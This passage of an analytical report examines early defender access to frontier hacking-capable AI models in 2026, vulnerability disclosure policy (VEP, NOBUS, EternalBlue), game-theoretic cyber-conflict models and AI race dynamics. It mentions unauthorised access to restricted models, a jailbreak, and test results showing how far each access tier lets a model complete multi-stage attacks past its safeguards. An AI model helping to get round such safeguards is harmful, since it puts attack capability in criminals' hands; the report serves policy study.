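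The companies also answer to the same government, which asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreigners in June. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what rival states would do, and weaker still for more burdensome controls, such as delaying a model that customers want. The two companies also could not impose controls on developers who publish their models' weights.

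### What did governments do with the time?

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States and four allies) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop interprets the warning to mean that advanced hacking abilities will be broadly available within the year, even though AI companies are trying to withhold them.

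CyberScoop also notes that the agencies cited no secret evidence. Their estimate was somewhat shorter than the six to 12 months that Anthropic had given on 2 June for many other companies to have similar models. The agencies issued their warning eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Toner's terms, they were telling every organisation that the buffer was open, including those that no AI company had contacted.

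Slightly earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which covers coordinated repairs and early government access to new models.

To set up early access, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA had 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after the industry complained.

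The research institute IAPS explains that the government gets up to 30 days with the model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and then helps choose those partners. Officials may know better than a developer which waterworks or hospital groups are most exposed. But if they use the full 30 days, companies such as Mozilla start their repairs a month later while rivals keep working. With a lead of four months, defenders would lose a quarter of their time.

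The order created a voluntary clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding flaws, checking reports and distributing patches. According to the law firm Linklaters, it also includes provisions concerning rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The clearinghouse addresses the right problem, since checking and repair are much slower than discovery in the open-source figures. How much it can achieve depends on staff and money, and Ji and Lohn had complained that the government was cutting both at CISA.

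### What are the objections to giving defenders access first?

Homeland Security News Wire reported that unauthorised people had gained access to some restricted models. Stolen access is usually less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close an account but can't stop a thief who has the weights from using the model. Even so, a criminal with stolen access may do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

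Anthropic tested its three access levels by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to carry out ten multi-stage attacks, five times each. With an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, about as many as it would have with no safeguards. A stolen Defense Access account would therefore be of little use to an attacker, but a stolen Red Team Access account would be almost as useful as the unrestricted model. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for Red Team Access.

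Leaks also become more likely as more organisations join. By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. A programme that included them all would be harder to guard than one with 50 partners. The separate access levels help, because most defenders can do their work without permission to simulate attacks.

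Another objection is that early access favours large companies. The first partners could already hire excellent security staff, while a small hospital or a town's water supplier had to wait. The programme's rules initially made this worse. Quartz (2026) reports that partners had to keep what they learned inside the programme, so a bank that discovered a useful defence could not simply pass it on to a smaller bank. In May, Anthropic began allowing partners to share findings and tools with outsiders if they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

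Small organisations can still benefit from a programme without joining it, by installing the patches that large software makers release. But those patches don't cover software that only one clinic uses, or old equipment whose maker no longer releases patches. Since October, operators of critical infrastructure, smaller security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws have also been able to apply for Defense Access. Many small organisations have no one who could use it, so engineers on site would probably help them more than access would.

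Running the model is also expensive. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million that it writes, once the free credits were used up. A scan that reads 200 million tokens and writes 20 million would cost $7,500. A bank can afford that every month, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't. Free scans remove this cost, but the volunteer still has to check the findings and make the repairs.

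Some critics doubt that defenders needed the strongest model. Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Business customers used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers released 75 patches for serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The businesses were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers to respond to reports.

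This partly undermines the case for early access, because it suggests that a shortage of repairs held defenders back more than a shortage of good models. It also means the restriction did less harm, because defenders without Mythos Preview could still do a lot of useful work. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, still seemed to find more flaws than weaker ones. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But these were different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

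The most serious objection is that early access produced more flaw reports than maintainers could handle. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a small team that received 30 such reports and handled them one at a time would need more than a year. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million for use of its model and $4 million for open-source security groups. Partners can also use the model to write patches, but someone who knows the program still has to check that a patch breaks nothing.

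Anthropic's free scanning service may add to maintainers' workload, because it sends them findings that no person has reviewed. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of the 34 reports they had received from the service were not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine. The share they confirmed is far below the nine in ten that outside security firms had confirmed.

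Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws it reports to them from January 2027 onward. The company says other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret no longer protects users for long. It also planned to publish serious flaws that had passed the old deadline, after giving their maintainers 30 more days.

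A short disclosure deadline pressures a large company to make a repair it would otherwise neglect. It does much less when the maintainer is a volunteer already working as fast as possible, and publishing an unpatched flaw can help attackers more than users. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days when a maintainer is making progress. It also commits Anthropic to agreeing on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

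Users also get less time to install a patch before Anthropic publishes the full technical details of the flaw, 30 days instead of 45. If half of all machines install a typical patch within 100 days, and the same share of unpatched machines install it each day, about 19% will have it after 30 days and 27% after 45. Skilled attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch itself, so the longer delay mainly held back less skilled ones.

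Giving defenders access first still seems better than releasing the model to everyone at once without safeguards, which would have given attackers the same tool without speeding up repairs. But developers could have paid for more repair work from the start and sent maintainers only as many reports as they could handle, beginning with the most dangerous flaws.

### What would a fair test compare?

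Nobody can observe how the same months of 2026 would have gone without the restriction. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute, because it doesn't measure how many of them attackers would have used. Reports of attacks don't settle the question either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. The count would be very low if early access had worked perfectly and defenders had repaired the flaws in time, but also if the danger had been exaggerated, which is how Garrity interprets it.

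The result of any test also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers could have used it from the first day. If it had waited and released only a version with safeguards, more defenders would have had access at release, but the first partners would have started later. If it had kept the model to itself, many flaws would have stayed hidden until someone found them with a rival's model.

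A better test could use the first open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview. Researchers would run it on software as it stood in April 2026 and list the flaws it could both find and exploit. For each flaw, they would check whether a patch existed on the day the open-weight model came out and how many machines had installed it. They would also run the best models on public sale in April, because defenders did not need early access to find the flaws those models could find.

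Suppose the open-weight model finds 1,000 such flaws, and maintainers had patched 400 of them in time. If public models could already find 250 of the 400, early access accounts for at most 150. If half of the affected machines had installed those patches, the protection is equivalent to removing at most 75 of the 1,000 flaws from every machine. This estimate could understate Glasswing's effect, because some defenders may have started searching with public models only after Anthropic's announcement alarmed them.

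Researchers could also compare how many serious flaws the organisations that joined in April and those that joined in June had repaired after the first eight weeks. This would not prove much, because the first group was mostly software companies and the second included many infrastructure operators. Next time, a developer with more suitable applicants than it can admit at once could admit them in random order. Researchers could then use the later group to see what similar organisations achieve without the model. Randomising the order would add no delay overall, because some applicants would have to wait anyway.

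## When should a state fix a flaw that its rival can also find?

The companies in Project Glasswing looked for flaws to fix. An intelligence agency sometimes prefers to keep a flaw secret, because its hackers can use it to get into foreign computers until someone fixes it. But a rival may find the same flaw and use it against the agency's own country, and this becomes more likely as the rival gets closer in skill.

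### Why would an agency keep a flaw secret?

Suppose the US National Security Agency (NSA) finds a zero-day in an email program that a foreign army uses. The agency can keep the flaw secret and read the army's email. If it tells the program's maker instead, the maker releases a patch, and the agency loses its access once the army installs it. But American hospitals use the same program, and until they have a patch, anyone else who finds the flaw can read their email too.

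Buchanan explains in *Nobody But Us* that this conflict hardly existed for most of the history of code-breaking. In the Second World War, Germany encrypted its messages with the Enigma machine and the United States used a different one, SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without making their own messages less safe. Today, however, governments, terrorists and ordinary people use the same phones and operating systems.

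As Buchanan points out, an agency that discloses a flaw can still use it against targets that are slow to update.

The US government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board with members from intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value to spies, police and soldiers against the danger to American networks, companies and foreign relations. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the case a year later. Some flaws are exempt, such as those an agency has promised a foreign partner or a seller to keep secret.

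The White House published an unclassified charter for the VEP in November 2017. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official saying that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. Two years earlier, the NSA had said that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how many of those it had used before disclosing them.

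### What does "nobody but us" assume?

American officials use the term "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for flaws they think are safe to keep because exploiting them takes a capability that is too complex, expensive or hard to reach for anyone except the United States. Under this doctrine, the government tries to close the weaknesses that others could use and keeps the rest.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. If nobody else has those computers, he said, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get the flaw patched. Buchanan describes a possible real case. Many encrypted connections rely on the same few very large prime numbers, and by one estimate a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one of them in a year. That would open about two-thirds of the world's virtual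 private networks.

The NOBUS argument therefore applies only to a state with a lead. Buchanan says NOBUS capabilities exist in a "capability gap" between the United States and everyone else, and as the gap closes, fewer flaws qualify. He already believed in 2017 that the era of NOBUS was ending, because adversaries were becoming more sophisticated and technology companies were encrypting more by default.

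The doctrine is more convincing for flaws that take Hayden's four acres of supercomputers to exploit than for ordinary software flaws. A rival can't build that many computers quickly and in secret, but it needs no special equipment to notice a mistake in a program. Others besides the rival could also find the flaw. If three foreign agencies search independently and each has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%.

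### When does keeping a flaw pay?

Whether an agency should keep a flaw or fix it depends on how likely a rival is to find and use it. Let G be what the agency gains by keeping the flaw, D the damage to its own country if a rival finds and uses it, and p the probability that this happens. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × D, which means p must be below G/D.

As an illustration, if G is 10 and D is 100, the threshold is 10%. With a 5% chance of rediscovery, the agency expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it should keep the flaw. With a 20% chance, it expects to lose 20 for the same gain, so it should have the flaw fixed.

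Disclosure brings its own gains and losses. Suppose the agency can still collect intelligence worth 3 from foreign targets that never update, but attackers who study the patch do damage worth 5 to Americans who are slow to update. Disclosure then causes a net loss of 2, and keeping the flaw is the better choice as long as p is below 12%. The two corrections partly cancel out in this example, but they may not in a real case.

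If G comes from one operation that the agency may carry out some day, the gain stays the same while the risk grows over time. At 5.76% a year, the chance of rediscovery passes 11% after two years, so a flaw worth keeping in the first year may not be in the second. This is a good reason for the VEP's yearly reviews.

D is the hardest number to estimate. Some people argue that even a small chance of rediscovery justifies disclosure because the consequences could be severe. In the formula, this means that D is very large. If D were 1,000, the threshold would be 1%.

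### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the rediscovery rate. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had access to 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. The share was 5.76% of the stockpile in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the 14 years.

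Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Two different parties reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

The rates differ partly because the researchers looked at different flaws. The makers of Chrome and Android pay for reports of flaws, so many people search for them and may all find the same easy ones. Private exploit developers have a reason to look where others don't, and one advised searching the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to read. The studies also count different events. Herr and colleagues count duplicate reports, while Ablon and Bogart count the cases in which a secret flaw became public.

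An intelligence agency needs to know the chance that a rival agency finds the flaw and also keeps it secret, and neither rate measures this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism of the RAND figures, and Ablon and Bogart acknowledge it. They say the rate between two secret groups could be higher, because both may use similar methods, or lower, because such groups often stop searching a program once they have a few flaws in it.

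The 5.76% figure also looks low beside another of Ablon and Bogart's results. They estimate that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. If the risk of discovery is constant, as they assume, about 13.5% of flaws become public each year. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, which implies an even higher rate at the start.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two figures were calculated. The lifespan estimate leaves out flaws whose fate was uncertain and flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, whereas the stockpile figure includes both. The stockpile figure is also the median of the yearly rates, so a few bad years barely affect it. An agency that has just found a flaw should probably give more weight to the lifespan estimate.

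The next table uses each of these rates as the chance that a rival finds the illustrative flaw, which has a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 100.

| Rate | Chance of rediscovery | Result of keeping the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 5.76% | +4.2 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | −2.7 |
| Implied by Ablon and Bogart's average lifespan | 13.5% | −3.5 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | −11.9 |

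So the RAND data alone can support either decision. Herr and colleagues also had to correct the higher rates they published in July 2017, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gave as 15 to 20% a year. They removed duplicates created by Google's automatic testing and cases where one person had reported the same flaw twice. They also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of American secrets might explain up to a third of the zero-days that attackers used each year.

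When the July version came out, Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was that high, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or review its decisions more strictly. The corrected rates still support that advice for phones and browsers, where the potential damage is large and many people are searching for flaws.

### Do different AI models find the same flaws?

Both studies describe searches by people and by older automatic tools. There is much less evidence on AI models. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic compared models, one of them Chinese, and all of them found the same flaws. But the testers had given each model the same task, so we can't tell from this how often models would find the same flaws when searching freely.

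Anthropic also said it shortened its disclosure deadline because different models increasingly find the same flaws. It handles thousands of reports, so it is well placed to notice this trend. But it did not publish how often this happens, which it would need to do to show how much the danger has grown.

Better models could sharply raise the chance of rediscovery even if the two sides' models search in completely different ways. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the rival finds five at random. The chance that it finds the particular flaw you are keeping is 5%. If a better model lets the rival find 50, the chance rises to 50%. That is already five times the 10% threshold, and similar training data would raise it further.

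The argument that fixing a single flaw achieves little if the rival has 49 others is a serious reason to keep an occasional flaw secret, but a poor reason to keep most of them secret. Ablon and Bogart similarly write that if another flaw usually exists, users may gain only modest protection when someone discloses one. But a state that can find 50 flaws can disclose all 50, and if both states' flaws are random selections, about 25 of the rival's 50 will stop working once people install the patches.

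AI models also let agencies test whether a flaw is NOBUS ("nobody but us"), which they used to have to guess. The leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so the NSA can run those models on the program that contains the flaw. If one of them finds the flaw, it isn't NOBUS. If none does after many attempts, that is some evidence that the flaw is NOBUS, although a Chinese agency may have a stronger unpublished model or better tools for using the public ones.

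Such a test would also reduce the number of cases a board has to discuss. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 flaws in about four months. If an agency found a tenth as many and a board spent ten minutes on each, the board would need about 2,150 hours, more than a year of full-time work. With the test, the board could automatically disclose any flaw a public model can find and discuss only the rest.

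A rival may soon be able to find a flaw that only the best American model can find now. If the lead is six months, the agency has to divide those months between exploiting the flaw and getting it fixed. In the earlier example, the patch takes 60 days to write and its installation has a 30-day half-life. If the agency discloses the flaw at once, 25% of machines are still exposed when the rival catches up. If it keeps the flaw for 60 days first, 40% are exposed. If it keeps the flaw for 120 days, the patch comes out on the day the rival catches up, and every machine is exposed.

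### What went wrong with EternalBlue?

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker take over an unpatched machine over the network without the user clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows |
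| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May | The WannaCry ransomware spreads with the help of EternalBlue |
| 27 June | NotPetya, which destroys data, uses EternalBlue as one of its ways to spread |

The NSA is thought to have warned Microsoft because it had learned of the theft. The patch therefore came out a month before the exploit, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. NotPetya, which both governments blame on the Russian military, began as an attack on Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and did damage that American officials later put at about $10 billion.

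WannaCry came 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. At the typical installation speed in Lohn and Jackson's data, about a third of machines would have had the patch by the time of WannaCry and about half by NotPetya. People may well have installed it faster after WannaCry. But NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others on the same network, including patched ones, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole company.

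Nobody had to rediscover the flaw, so a better estimate of the rediscovery rate would not have prevented this. North Korea could use what the Shadow Brokers had published even with far less skill than the NSA. NOBUS depends both on a weaker rival being unable to find the flaw and on the agency keeping its own secrets.

The probability in the threshold formula should therefore include theft. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.76% in a year and the chance of a leak is 5%, the combined chance is about 10.5%, and the illustrative flaw is no longer worth keeping. This calculation may understate the harm from leaks, because a thief can take a whole collection of exploits at once, whereas a rival usually rediscovers flaws one at a time.

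The leaked collection also offers a little evidence on rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in it, which would be a rate of 20%. They warn against reading much into such a small sample, and nobody outside the NSA knows whether these five were typical.

The case against the agency is strong but not conclusive. The agency probably gained a lot of intelligence in those five years, and the victims could have installed the patch. Still, if Microsoft had released the patch years earlier, far more machines would have had it by May 2017, and many of those without it would have been replaced. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* links the leak to the demands for openness about the VEP, and the government published the charter seven months after the leak.

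### What do models of cyber conflict recommend?

The threshold formula treats the rival as a source of risk, but a real rival also decides what to do with the flaws it finds. Three papers use simple models to study how the two sides' decisions interact.

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) considers two countries that use the same software. A country that finds a flaw can stockpile it for attacks or get it fixed. Fixing it also protects the rival, but stockpiling it leaves the finder's own citizens exposed. The paper concludes that the countries will find it hard to settle on defence, because at least one will usually prefer to be aggressive.

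Suppose, for illustration, that each country has one flaw. Keeping it secret gains the owner 10, harms the other country by 20 and exposes the owner to a 5% chance of losing 100. If both countries keep their flaws secret, each can expect 10 − 20 − 5, or −15. If both disclose, each gets 0. But whatever the other does, a country is better off by 5 if it keeps its own flaw secret, so both do, and each ends up worse off than if both had disclosed.

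If the countries are instead close to parity and the chance of rediscovery is 20%, keeping a flaw leaves its owner 10 worse off on balance, whatever the other country does. Parity has removed the conflict between each country's own interest and their shared interest, so both will disclose without needing a treaty or any trust in each other.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of Cyber Conflict*, ask when a country should use an exploit that may stop working. They assume that the stakes change over time, so an attack might be of little use one month and vital the next. "Stealth" is the chance that an exploit still works after the country has used it. "Persistence" is the chance that an unused exploit still works the next month. A country should wait for high stakes when persistence is high and stealth is low, and use the exploit sooner when persistence is low or stealth is high.

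For example, suppose the stakes each month are the roll of a six-sided die, stealth is 50% and persistence is 80%. Under the best policy, a working exploit is worth 7.5 at the start of a month. Using it now lowers the chance of still having it next month from 80% to 50%, an expected loss of 30% of 7.5, or 2.25. The country should therefore attack whenever the stakes are 3 or more. The table gives the result for other values.

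| Persistence per month | Lowest roll at which the country should attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 6 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 60% | 1 |

When a rival gets better at finding flaws, it can find and repair more of those in its own systems. The persistence of exploits against those systems falls, so a country that used to save its exploits for an emergency now has a reason to use them on almost any occasion. Axelrod and Iliev apply similar reasoning to Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It relied on several zero-days, any of which someone might have fixed, so its makers had good reason not to wait. However, Axelrod and Iliev's model has only one decision-maker and leaves out the danger that the same flaw poses to the attacker's own country.

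*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao and colleagues, 2017) models both sides and gives them more choices. In each round, a player can attack, patch, stockpile a flaw or do nothing, without knowing which flaws the opponent has found. Patching can reveal the flaw to the opponent. Attacking can too, because the victim may capture the exploit and use it against the attacker. The paper applies the model to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automatic systems attacked each other and patched themselves.

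Their model is less favourable to aggression than that of Moore and his colleagues, since a player may do better by disclosing a flaw than by attacking. An opponent who is good at copying exploits can make an attack too risky. For example, if an attacker would gain 10 from an attack but lose 30 if the exploit were copied, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of a copy is below a third. That chance is much more likely to exceed a third against a near-equal opponent than against a weak one.

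### Does parity favour disclosure or early use?

Parity can favour either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, depending mainly on who runs the software. If both countries depend on it, as they do on Windows or Linux, parity raises the danger at home and favours disclosure. If mainly the rival uses it, the danger at home is small. With a gain of 10 from keeping the flaw and a possible loss of only 5, the chance of rediscovery would have to exceed 200% to justify fixing it, so even certain rediscovery would not be enough. But the flaw will not stay usable for long, so the country has an incentive to exploit it early.

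This roughly matches the policy of the Obama White House, which, according to Buchanan, generally wanted to exploit flaws in software its targets used and report flaws in American software. The rule doesn't work for shared software, where most of the difficult cases are. Countries may also come to use different software. If China replaces American programs with its own, each side will know of more flaws that threaten only the other, and parity will give them less reason to fix flaws.

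Using an exploit early can be dangerous in a crisis. If two near-equal countries both hold exploits that may soon stop working, each has a reason to attack before the other repairs its systems. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out retaliation and the risk of starting a war, which are both good reasons to wait.

The time needed to build an exploit gives defenders little protection. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days between discovering a flaw and having a working exploit. A country that starts on a patch only after learning of a rival's discovery will usually be too late.

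### Do cyber operations work only against weaker opponents?

An exploit's value also depends on what a country can achieve with it. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that cyber operations have affected the battlefield "only under conditions of significant overmatch", meaning when the attacker was far stronger. If they are right, an exploit is much less useful as a weapon against an equal, so a country loses less by disclosing the flaw.

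Their examples are Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, the American operation against Islamic State's online networks in 2016 and the recent American operation in Venezuela, where Caracas briefly lost power as US forces arrived. They contrast these with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when hackers from Russia tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and power supply but did limited damage, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly.

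Of these few cases, only Ukraine's involved rivals near parity, and even that is debatable because Russia had the larger army and very experienced hackers. Ukraine had years of practice against Russian attacks and a lot of help from Western governments and companies, so its success may owe more to preparation than to equal strength.

The attackers in the other cases were also much stronger on the ground, and such armies tend to win with or without cyber operations. Russia, for example, would very probably have beaten Georgia without any hacking. Bahrami and colleagues admit that cyber operations only supported these campaigns, and that the operation against Islamic State had little connection with the daily fighting. The cases therefore do not show that superiority made the cyber operations effective.

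Bahrami and colleagues also give explanations that apply whether the attacker is stronger than its rival or equal to it. Commanders need attacks that work at a set time and can be repeated, and cyber attacks are poor at both. They cite research which suggests that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. A country that reveals an exploit to frighten a rival also shows the rival what to repair.

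Lohn is more careful about Ukraine. He writes that the limited role of cyber attacks there lends "some credence" to the view that they help an attacker less than people used to think. He adds that such judgements may undervalue the steady collection of information. Bahrami and colleagues exclude espionage from their claim and accept that it has often succeeded.

That exception can change whether an agency should keep or fix a flaw. If the agency is saving an exploit for a war with an equal, and the exploit's likely value falls from 10 to 3, the threshold for disclosure falls to 3%. Even the lowest yearly rediscovery rate is above that, so the agency should disclose the flaw. If it is using the exploit to read a foreign government's email, the claim about battlefields is no reason to stop.

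Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to change the military side of this question, because people can prepare and run only a few attacks at a time. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. An attacker who can disable power stations faster than the defender can restart them could do lasting harm, even if the damage to each station is reversible. The lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking systems, and Cisco, which sells security products, so both employers benefit when governments take this prospect seriously. The comparison is still useful for equal rivals. When both use AI to attack faster, the one that has prepared its repairs and can also recover faster will have the advantage.

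## Can the leader slow its own development without being overtaken?

Pacing, or deliberately slow development, uses up a lead more directly than any other control. If a company is seven months ahead and stops for seven months while its rival continues, the rival catches up. The company can safely stop for longer only if the rival also slows down or would gain little by catching up. The debate over pacing is mostly about whether either condition holds.

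### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

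A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower stays behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, which is true when s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses:

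s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table gives it for several leads.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead makes the race safer, as the lead-only position holds. But halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead.

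In this model, the time a leader can spend on safety without being overtaken is its lead plus whatever time the follower spends on safety. Suppose that full precautions take a year and the leader is seven months ahead. With an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions, so the leader can spend only seven months on safety, which leaves a 42% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower has more to lose from a disaster and spends six months on precautions, so the leader can spend the full twelve months and still finish a month ahead.

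How much the leader can slow down depends on its lead over the closest team, which may be in the same country. OpenAI took less than a month to match Claude Mythos Preview. With a lead of one month and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster in this example is 92%. If a law made all American companies take the same precautions, the nearest unrestrained rival would be a Chinese company about seven months behind, and the chance would fall to 42%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why a company acting alone can slow down far less than a country can.

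When all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams raises the average chance of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, that chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### When is a close race the safer one?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, the race lasts several rounds, and in each one a country can deploy the technology it has or wait until it understands it better. A country that is behind has to deploy the most advanced technology it can build to have any chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. In one example, deploying while behind has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for the same performance after catching up.

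A gap is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If the laggard has little hope of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is far enough behind to need to cheat but close enough for cheating to work.

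So a policy of keeping China behind could make the race more dangerous if it leaves Chinese developers close enough to gamble. A seven-month lead may well be small enough for that, though a lead of several years probably isn't. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, or to discourage both sides from deploying the technology. They do not recommend that outsiders adjust the gap.

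The other complication is luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker team win sometimes. A team that is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how much a small advantage matters.

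For example, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time if decisiveness (m) is 1, 73% of the time if it is 10, and almost always if it is 100. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a team's chances, so both teams are careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the race to build a bomb had become secret and hurried.

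Decisiveness also determines whether it helps teams to know how far ahead they are. Teams can relax if they discover that the gap is large, but they cut corners to win if it is small. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, where a team ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues, who assume complete decisiveness, usually find that this knowledge is harmful, but it can help when enmity is low. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

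A country that doesn't know its rival's true capabilities can end up racing needlessly. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, it had built 40. Published tests of Chinese models, such as AISI's, can prevent such mistakes. But if winning ever brings a very large advantage, the same tests could do harm by showing both sides that the race is close.

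### What if second place is worth having?

In all three models, the race ends when one side wins the only prize. The formula Δ/e also holds only if the higher score always wins. Without that assumption, a larger lead still tends to make the leader safer when both sides know where they stand, but no exact lead makes it secure. Less enmity means less risk in all three models.

AI development may have no finish line, because each new model is soon out of date. If so, a country that comes second with one model loses some sales and some military advantage until its next one. In the mathematical models, this means a low e. If e is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. In the example with a year of precautions, that lead is about five weeks. Anthropic and the newsletter ChinAI disagree about how fast a new AI model could change the military balance, which is largely a disagreement about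 e.

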